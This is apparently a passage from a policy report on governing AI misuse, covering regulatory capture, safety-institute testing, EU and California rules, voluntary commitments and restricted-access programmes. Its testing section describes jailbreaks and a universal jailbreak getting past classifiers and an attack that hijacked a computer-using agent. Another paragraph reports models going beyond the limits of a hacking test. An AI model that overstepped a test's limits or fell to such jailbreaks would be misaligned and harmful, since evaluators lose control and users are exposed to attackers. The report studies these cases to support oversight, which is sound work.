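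Academic researchers can only partly solve this problem, because many have ties to the same companies. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. They also cite a study in which most of the computer science professors examined had at some point worked for or received money from large technology companies. They criticise a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy because five of its 17 authors had business ties that it did not list. The article later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming those affiliations.

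One way an industry can capture regulators is by overwhelming them with technical information that only it can supply. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI. After adjusting for the length of each comment, they found that universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses.

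This is good evidence that companies do not flood the public comment process with research, but much weaker evidence that they lack influence. Tran and colleagues measured what people cited, not how agencies responded, and some earlier studies found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Companies also have large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Trade associations, which usually represent industry, cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses, so companies may leave some of the detailed argument to them.

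*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a different defence, arguing that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades. Even if this is right, companies can also capture policy by delaying it. Casper and colleagues compare some arguments for waiting with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which stressed scientific uncertainty for decades to put off regulation.

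The fourth recommendation partly addresses capture, since officials who also hear from universities, civil society and the public depend less on any one company's account. The comment study suggests that these groups have plenty to contribute. Disclosing financial interests would help officials weigh what they hear. But neither measure gives outsiders the companies' private data, and officials may need legal powers to obtain it.

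### Vague advice and incomplete evidence

A policymaker who accepts all four recommendations may still not know what to do. Few would object to "collaborate closely," but it is almost impossible to enforce. *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018) explains that the recommendations were meant to highlight areas for further investigation rather than to serve as specific proposals. That was reasonable in 2018, when there were few cases to study, but it is less satisfactory now.

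Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for regulation, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union fully met nine of the goals and the United Kingdom met one. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can justify delaying substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce knowledge.

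They are responding to people who want to wait for stronger evidence. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. But lawyers commonly advise companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. Unless the law requires companies to document dangers, the evidence that policymakers are waiting for may never exist.

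*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, treats modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. This matters most for rare catastrophes, because a government that required observed harm before acting on AI and biological weapons would have to wait for an epidemic.

Casper and colleagues are less convincing about costs. They call the burden of mistakenly requiring a company to register a model "practically negligible", which is fair if registration only means filling in a form. But laboratory trials like the one in Boston are slow and expensive, so requiring one for every new model would be a serious obstacle. The 2018 test of commensurate benefits would favour cheap reporting for many models and expensive trials for the few that might be most dangerous. Officials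 also need enough expertise to understand the reports they receive. Casper and colleagues describe the relationship as a "two-way street", in which researchers help policymakers write sound rules and policymakers help researchers get information.

### Secrecy and refusal

Policymakers and researchers cannot tell each other everything, even when they want to cooperate. Intelligence agencies have to protect their sources, companies have trade secrets, and neither should publish a working method of attack. Governments can get around some of these limits by giving security clearances to a few outside researchers or by employing technical staff in AI security institutes. But a researcher who has seen secret evidence cannot publish it, so everyone else has to trust the conclusion. This weakens the independent checking that makes outside researchers valuable. Officials can limit the damage by keeping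 secret only the details an attacker could use and publishing the rest.

Some researchers do not want to help security agencies at all. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Such researchers have a serious point, because an agency that learns about a weakness in a widely used AI system might keep it secret and exploit it rather than get it fixed.

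Researchers who object to such agencies can still advise legislators, answer public consultations or work with civilian bodies. If they withdraw from policy altogether, officials will write rules anyway, with advice from the people who remain, many of whom will have commercial interests.

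## How well has cooperation between governments and researchers worked?

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have together found and fixed many weaknesses in AI safeguards. But most of this work depends on the companies' consent, and the American government publishes less of what it learns than it did in 2024. The European Union and California now have laws governing AI companies, although the newest American and international commitments carry no penalties.

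### Testing by AI security institutes

Britain set up the first AI security institute in November 2023, and the United States soon followed. Neither institute could require companies to give it access to their models, so both relied on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute, later renamed CAISI, access to major new models before and after release.

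That autumn the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a limited period before its release. They published their findings, which NIST (the American standards agency that houses CAISI) describes in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. In most of the cases they tried, publicly known jailbreaks (techniques for making a model give help that should be blocked) got past the model's built-in safeguards.

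By 2025 the institutes were attacking safeguards continuously instead of testing a model once before its release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes unusually deep access. The testers got early versions of Anthropic's classifiers, the classifiers' scores for each attempt, internal documents on known weaknesses, and models with no protection at all. A tester can develop an attack against an unprotected model, then refine the attack to get past stronger and stronger defences.

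The testers found that certain false statements in a request could get it past an early classifier, and Anthropic patched the weakness. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, which works on many different harmful requests. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response, because a patch would have stopped only that one attack.

CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that CAISI first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

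UK AISI worked with OpenAI from May 2025 on safeguards against biological misuse. The two teams met roughly once a week, and the institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some of these led OpenAI to change its product or retrain parts of its classifiers. To speed up the work, OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts for the testers. By the end, the testers could get past all the safeguards only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

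OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these accounts and chose which flaws to describe. But CAISI and UK AISI endorsed them publicly, and NIST credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements". These cases are among the clearest successes of cooperation on misuse, because outside experts found specific weaknesses and the companies fixed them before any known attacker used them.

### Secret testing in the United States

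CAISI has since lost much of its independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months and has not been permanently replaced. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

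In June 2026, Hsiao relayed a report that the Trump administration had told the centre to stop publishing assessments of leading models (*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. According to two former officials, the administration then asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while supporters hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money.

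The main American testing scheme now comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. Security agencies write a classified test of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers who take part then give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before releasing it to selected partners.

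The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out any licensing or permit requirement, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes in *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*. The administration settled the details in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. It had still not published those details in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later withheld key documents from a non-profit that had sued for them, despite having reached an agreement with it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

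Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn from them. But outside researchers also cannot see how the government reports results or what happens to a model that does badly. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

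The testing may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei largely approves, arguing that the NSA is the only federal agency with enough skilled staff to test the best models. Even so, companies turned away in secret have no published rule to appeal to, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat them equally.

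### Britain's access to American models

Britain's institute has more money than CAISI, but Britain has no frontier developer as large as the American ones, so the institute depends on American companies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute in September 2026. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that later that month the White House wanted to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British did, "because they're American companies".

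The White House dropped this request in October, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute's access therefore depended first on a company's choice and then on a foreign government's, and British officials had no legal means of changing either.

Testing can also go wrong. On 3 August 2026 UK AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had sometimes gone beyond the limits of a hacking test, which began on 25 July and used artificial networks designed to resemble real ones. OpenAI then called for better monitoring, agreed conditions for stopping a test, and clearer rules on whom to tell when something goes wrong. An institute has to let a model use dangerous abilities in order to measure them, so it needs precautions much like the developer's.

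### Nuclear secrets and broken codes

A company cannot easily test whether its model gives away nuclear secrets, because its staff are not supposed to know them. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, does know them, but it cannot read users' conversations with Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic and the NNSA have worked together on this problem since 2024. The NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, without either having to hand over its most sensitive information.

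In early tests, the classifier sorted conversations correctly 96% of the time. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* says Anthropic has used it on real conversations, with good early results. Anthropic also promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could copy it.

A classifier that is accurate in tests can still raise many false alarms in practice, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear technology is harmless. Suppose one in 10,000 such conversations is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, it would flag about 10,000 harmless ones and at most 100 dangerous ones. The company would still need people or other software to sort through the flagged conversations, and outsiders cannot check how well the system works without seeing the conversations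 and the secret criteria.

Cooperation over encryption has had more visible effects. Encryption scrambles payments and messages so that only the intended recipient can read them, and relies on mathematical problems too hard to solve in practice. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might break some encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

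The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether they all did. In early December 2026 the NSA publicly urged organisations to move to newer encryption, and OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some older encryption. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

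This is close to what Brundage and colleagues wanted when they asked researchers to warn the people concerned about harmful applications. The NSA also told the public to upgrade, which eases the worry that a security agency would keep a weakness secret to exploit it. But the private discussions had begun in the summer, so banks and hospitals, which can take years to replace their encryption, lost several months in which they could have started.

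### Shared intelligence and shared evidence

Companies also tell one another and governments about misuse they have seen. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to exchange information about threats and weaknesses. Such warnings matter because a user banned by one company can move to a competitor. A tip from OpenAI led to one of Anthropic's 2026 cases.

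Nobody has published figures on how many warnings the companies exchange or how many lead to action, so the effect on misuse is unknown. The arrangements work badly when a company has to report its own failure. For example, OpenAI reported the Medicare breach late.

The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments a common account of the evidence and, by design, makes no policy recommendations. Governments commissioned it at the first AI safety summit, held in England in November 2023. More than 100 experts contribute, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and about 30 countries have nominated members of its advisory panel.

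This restraint helps governments that disagree about regulation accept the same facts. A minister who opposes new laws can still use the report's findings on cyberattacks. But a government can also endorse the whole report and do nothing. It is hard to trace any particular decision to the report, although Bengio helped draft the European Union's code of practice, which contains the most detailed rules for frontier models so far.

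### Binding rules in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that sell general-purpose AI models in Europe, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and about 1,000 participants commented. The drafters also held separate workshops with developers. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, complained that this gave developers privileged access.

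The code's chapter on safety and security covers only the most capable models. A developer that signs it must assess the risk that the model will help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, among other dangers. The developer must send its assessment to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, by the time it puts the model on the market, but the public sees at most a summary. It must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

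Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the AI Act either way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. Meta refused, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also lets a panel of independent scientists alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, which gives researchers a formal role after the code has been drafted.

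California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires less. It follows much of the advice in the report that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report any critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours.

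Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. By comparison, the largest European fine for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would be $1.5 billion. SB 53 also doesn't require outside audits; a developer only has to say how much it used outside evaluators.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, covering mostly deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their own developers in dangerous ways. Ordinary fraud with a chatbot would not count, and an intrusion like the Medicare breach might not either. Officials may therefore learn about the worst cases of misuse through the law, but about most others from reports that companies choose to publish.

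### Voluntary commitments and a leaked bill

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Under its main steps, each company is to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and form a board committee to study the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

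The reports therefore go to the company's own directors. Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, but by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Independent audits would still improve on SB 53 if companies carried them out properly, and the text allows for the steps to become law later. Until then, a company that stopped its audits would face little more than embarrassment.

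The Paris Call, issued on 9 November 2026, deals with misuse more directly. According to the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signers commit to a common framework for testing frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. They agree to publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support independent testing "where appropriate", and to have ways to shut models down.

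The Call is vaguer about incidents. Its signers "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious ones, but it sets no deadline, names no body to receive reports and provides no penalty. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the Call lacked effective means of enforcement.

Early lists of the Call's signers differ. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups, and adds that others could still join. The Dutch government's list has nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list, so the Call leaves out several of the most important developers and the two governments with the most influence over them.

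In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

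That standard would be difficult to meet, because trials of how much AI helps with biological weapons have been too imprecise to show whether a model is dangerous, and a court would probably want firmer evidence. The draft bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The bill will have no legal force unless Congress passes it. People who fear regulatory capture will worry that a company proposed it, but publishing the draft at least lets them see what the company is asking for and object.

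### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators often rely on a company's employees to explain how its models and safeguards work. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

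The three reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with the evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information. If a company could not trust its staff with details of an unreleased model or a weak safeguard, it would probably give outside evaluators less access. But employees who think an unwise message to an evaluator could get them fired may say only what a lawyer has approved. Outsiders would need to see the messages to judge who is right. The case is about open communication between companies and evaluators, not misuse itself.

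Existing legal protections are poorly suited to this situation. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to government authorities or to responsible people within the company, but METR is neither. In the Paris Call, which OpenAI signed a month after the dismissals, governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers, and developers recognise the importance of reporting lines that protect their researchers. Neither provision clearly covers an employee's ordinary conversations with an evaluator.

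### Legal risk for independent testers

Researchers who test AI models without the company's invitation risk losing their accounts or, in principle, being sued. Testing a safeguard usually requires trying to make the model break its rules, which the company's terms of use often forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) argued that these risks discourage useful research. It asked companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

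Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith computer security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy helps a researcher who finds a way to steal data from a chatbot, but it is less clear that it covers one who tests whether the chatbot will help with fraud. It also doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

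The European code of practice contains the strongest promise so far to protect independent researchers. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for their tests or published findings, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as leaving users' private data alone and following the company's disclosure policy. A researcher whom a signatory has accepted as an evaluator is therefore much better protected than someone who finds a weakness by chance, even though that person's findings may be just as useful.

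### The four recommendations of 2018

Companies and governments have made the most progress on Brundage and colleagues' third recommendation, which includes red teaming, because red teaming helps developers improve their own products. They have done less where cooperation would require them to share control or reveal unwelcome results.

| Recommendation in 2018 | What exists in late 2026 | Main weakness |
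|---|---|---|
| Policymakers work closely with technical researchers | AI security institutes, the nuclear classifier, and rules in Europe and California that experts helped to shape | Britain and the United States still rely on voluntary access, and the main American tests are secret |
| Researchers take dual use seriously and warn the people concerned | Companies test for dangerous abilities before release, and told the US government about their progress on breaking encryption | Companies mostly decide whom to warn and when, and staff may fear speaking to evaluators |
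| The AI field borrows methods from computer security | Widespread red teaming, rewards for reporting flaws, and quick fixes for some of them | Uninvited testers have little legal protection |
| More people join the discussion | A wide consultation on the European code, an international report on the evidence, and civil society signers of the Paris Call | Company leaders and the president signed the American commitment, and the public cannot read the testing framework |

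## Can restricting access to AI models prevent misuse?

Restricting access to an AI model can delay misuse and make it rarer, but it also keeps the model from people who would use it well. Anderljung and Hazell call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents, how much good use it blocks, and how soon somebody releases a similar model without the restriction.

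### Harm prevented and value lost

Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into stages. Someone first acquires the means to do harm, usually an AI model plus other things such as laboratory equipment or social media accounts. They then misuse the model, and the misuse hurts people. Society can restrict the means, limit the harm as it spreads, or respond afterwards. With AI-written propaganda, for example, a developer could train its model to refuse to write it, a social network could stop it from spreading, and a court could punish whoever paid for it.

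Those who intervene after a model has been used have better evidence of misuse. A social network can see a message's content and sender, while the model's developer may see only a request for persuasive text. Restrictions on models are blunter, so Anderljung and Hazell reserve them for cases where later measures are too weak, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can be targeted in some way.

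Anderljung and Hazell think restricting access is justified for AI that can design poisons. In 2021 two researchers altered a drug discovery program so that it searched for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Running on an old laptop, it listed more than 40,000 within hours and rated some of them deadlier than known chemical weapons. Nobody can protect a whole population from an unfamiliar poison, so Anderljung and Hazell favour keeping such programs on a company's servers, filtering out the most toxic results, and approving exceptions for scientists who need them. They expect checks by custom chemical manufacturers to matter even more. Restrictions on scam emails are much harder to target, because the emails can look just like advertisements, and a model that refused to write them would also refuse a lot of honest marketing.

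To judge a restriction, Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios. One compares the total harm from misuse, M, with the total value of good uses, U. The other compares the share of the harm that the restriction prevents, a, with the share of the value that it destroys, b. The result is the harm prevented divided by the value lost:

(M / U) × (a / b) = aM / bU

Ignoring the cost of running it, a restriction is better than nothing if the harm it prevents divided by the value it destroys is above 1. For example, a model might be worth $100 million a year to biologists and cause $20 million a year in expected harm. A narrow filter that prevents 90% of the harm and destroys 10% of the value would score 1.8. A broad filter that blocks nearly all biology, preventing 95% of the harm and destroying 80% of the value, would score 0.24.

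If the expected harm is raised to $200 million to allow for a small chance of an epidemic, the broad filter scores 2.4 and passes. It is still worse than the narrow filter, because it costs $70 million more and prevents only $10 million more harm. A developer should therefore compare restrictions with one another as well as with doing nothing. M is the hardest number to estimate. When specialists forecast the chance of a catastrophic man-made outbreak, the middle half of their answers spanned a factor of 200, which is enough to move a score from one side of 1 to the other.

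### From staged release to verified users

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues suggested two ways to limit access. Researchers in especially risky areas could assess the dangers of a result before deciding how much to publish. A company could also keep a model on its own servers and let customers send it requests, so that the company could limit how fast anyone used the model and forbid malicious use in its terms of service.

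OpenAI tried restricting access in February 2019 with GPT-2, which could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It published only the smallest version at first because it feared the model would be used for fake news and spam, then released three larger versions in May, August and November. The pauses gave outside researchers time to study how people might misuse the model. But by August two recent graduates had trained their own copy of the largest version with about $50,000 worth of computing. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, which could mean either that the delay worked or that it was never necessary.

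Most frontier developers have adopted the second idea, which also lets them sell one model in several forms. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work, but only vetted users can use Mythos.

A developer can also give customers a model's results without letting them instruct it. Since August 2026, Anthropic's business customers have been able to have Mythos scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer a model directly. Honest customers lose little under this arrangement. However, a list of flaws in widely used code would also interest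 an attacker, so Anthropic still has to make sure that customers scan only their own code.

Identity checks let a developer be stricter with strangers and more generous with professionals it knows, which is the idea behind trusted access programmes. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that safety systems usually lack the real-world context of a request, so they refuse some legitimate users and help some harmful ones. It proposes giving dual-use answers only to verified users.

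### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public. Nolan (2026) reported that the company was concerned the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised these and later participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model (*Project Glasswing*). The programmer Willison (2026) wrote that the purpose was to give the software industry time to prepare.

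Within about two months the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In June Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a newspaper report cited by Techzine.

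Anthropic chose the members in consultation with the American government. In June, after Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards on Fable 5, the government overruled Anthropic and used export controls to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DIGIT reports that officials restored access for a group of American organisations on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating for other members in the United States and abroad.

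About 200 organisations is a small fraction of those that need protection. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need the most advanced tools. It could not release the model to all of them because it lacked safeguards strong and precise enough to stop attackers from using the model, and it knew of no other developer that had them.

### Who gets into the Cyber Verification Program?

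Anthropic's wider scheme for security professionals has had three levels since October 2026. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Main permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
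| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations only | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | 25 | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Firms that want Red Team Access must also prove their experience. An established testing firm can cite a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work.

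Anthropic decides who gets Specialized Access, but it reviews every application with the American government. Existing Glasswing members receive this access without a new review for the models they already use. Companies whose main business is not defensive may be ineligible. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, though government testing teams can still apply. It also considers whether somebody could force an applicant to hand over its access.

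Approved users still may not use the models for extortion, election interference or the mass destruction of data, among other things. By default, Anthropic keeps records of their activity to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees violations. These rules should exclude most casual criminals, but they also limit some capable defenders, since independent researchers can get only the lowest level of access, however skilled they are.

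### Why Anthropic wants verified users in biology

Anthropic argues that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, because in such areas "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". The same experiment can have medical or harmful uses. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. A skilled attacker can therefore describe dangerous work as medical research. If an attacker and a medical researcher send the same words, a classifier given only those words has to treat them alike, so it will either help the attacker or block the researcher.

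The argument about classifiers is sound for identical requests, though a long conversation may contain clues that a single question does not. It is weaker as a case for limiting access to verified users, because checking people's identities does not reveal their intentions either. The users in Anthropic's five biological cases were working scientists, and the army researcher whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would have passed almost any check of identity and employment.

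Verification also lets the company compare a user's requests with the project the user described, and know whom to report if they do not match. Verified users risk their jobs and reputations if they misuse the model. Anonymous strangers, including most novices, never get access to the capability. A trusted access programme therefore protects well against outsiders, but much less well against a malicious insider at a respectable laboratory.

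Access restrictions have greatly hindered legitimate researchers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. It said the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months, which would have made users in every other field wait as well. Even after the August update, professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for dual-use work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

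By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through a dedicated verification programme. OpenAI has a similar programme, but only for select institutions that already have service agreements with it. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". A large drug company can assign somebody to handle the paperwork, but a student, a small charity or a laboratory in a country that the developer does not serve may have no way to get access.

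The trade-off depends heavily on how many researchers get full access. In the earlier example with $200 million of expected harm, the broad filter destroyed 80% of the model's value. If verified researchers account for three quarters of that loss and get full access, the loss falls to 20%. Even if their access reduces the harm prevented from 95% to 90%, the score rises from 2.4 to 9. But if they account for only a tenth of the loss, 72% of the model's value is still lost and the score is only 2.5. A slow or selective verification programme therefore loses most of its potential benefit.

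Another option is to control the data used to train biological models. Yassif, of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports growing support for managed access to some data on human pathogens, because developers could use it to train models with dangerous abilities. Unlike a filter on Claude, this might also limit what open-weight models can do, as long as their developers don't already have the data.

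### Resold access and copied abilities

Identity checks fail if the person using an account is not the person the developer checked. Resellers open accounts with false identities or stolen payment details, then sell access to people the developer has banned or does not serve. One account in Anthropic's biological cases carried requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. Mixing customers also makes monitoring harder because no one person's pattern of behaviour stands out.

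Thieves can also steal a legitimate customer's login keys, which is why the Cyber Verification Program limits the number of users and requires keys to expire within seven days. These rules cannot stop an approved employee from selling results, but they make it harder for an outsider to use a stolen key for long.

A rival developer can use a restricted service to copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually larger, model. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of doing it secretly with Claude since February 2026. It attributes the largest campaign to Alibaba and counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The accused laboratories are Anthropic's competitors, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence.

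Copying an AI model can enable misuse because the copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic found that a distilled model, which is trained on another model's answers, can become better at dangerous biological or hacking tasks even if those answers hardly mention them, since general reasoning skill helps with both. Strict limits on access may make distillation harder. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public could not use.

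### How much time does a restriction buy?

Restricting access to a closed model is much less effective when anyone can download a comparable one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

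The gap between open-weight and frontier models is wider in cybersecurity. In October, *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put it at six to seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a gap of four to seven months with slightly older models, down from the six to ten months the institute measured through most of 2025.

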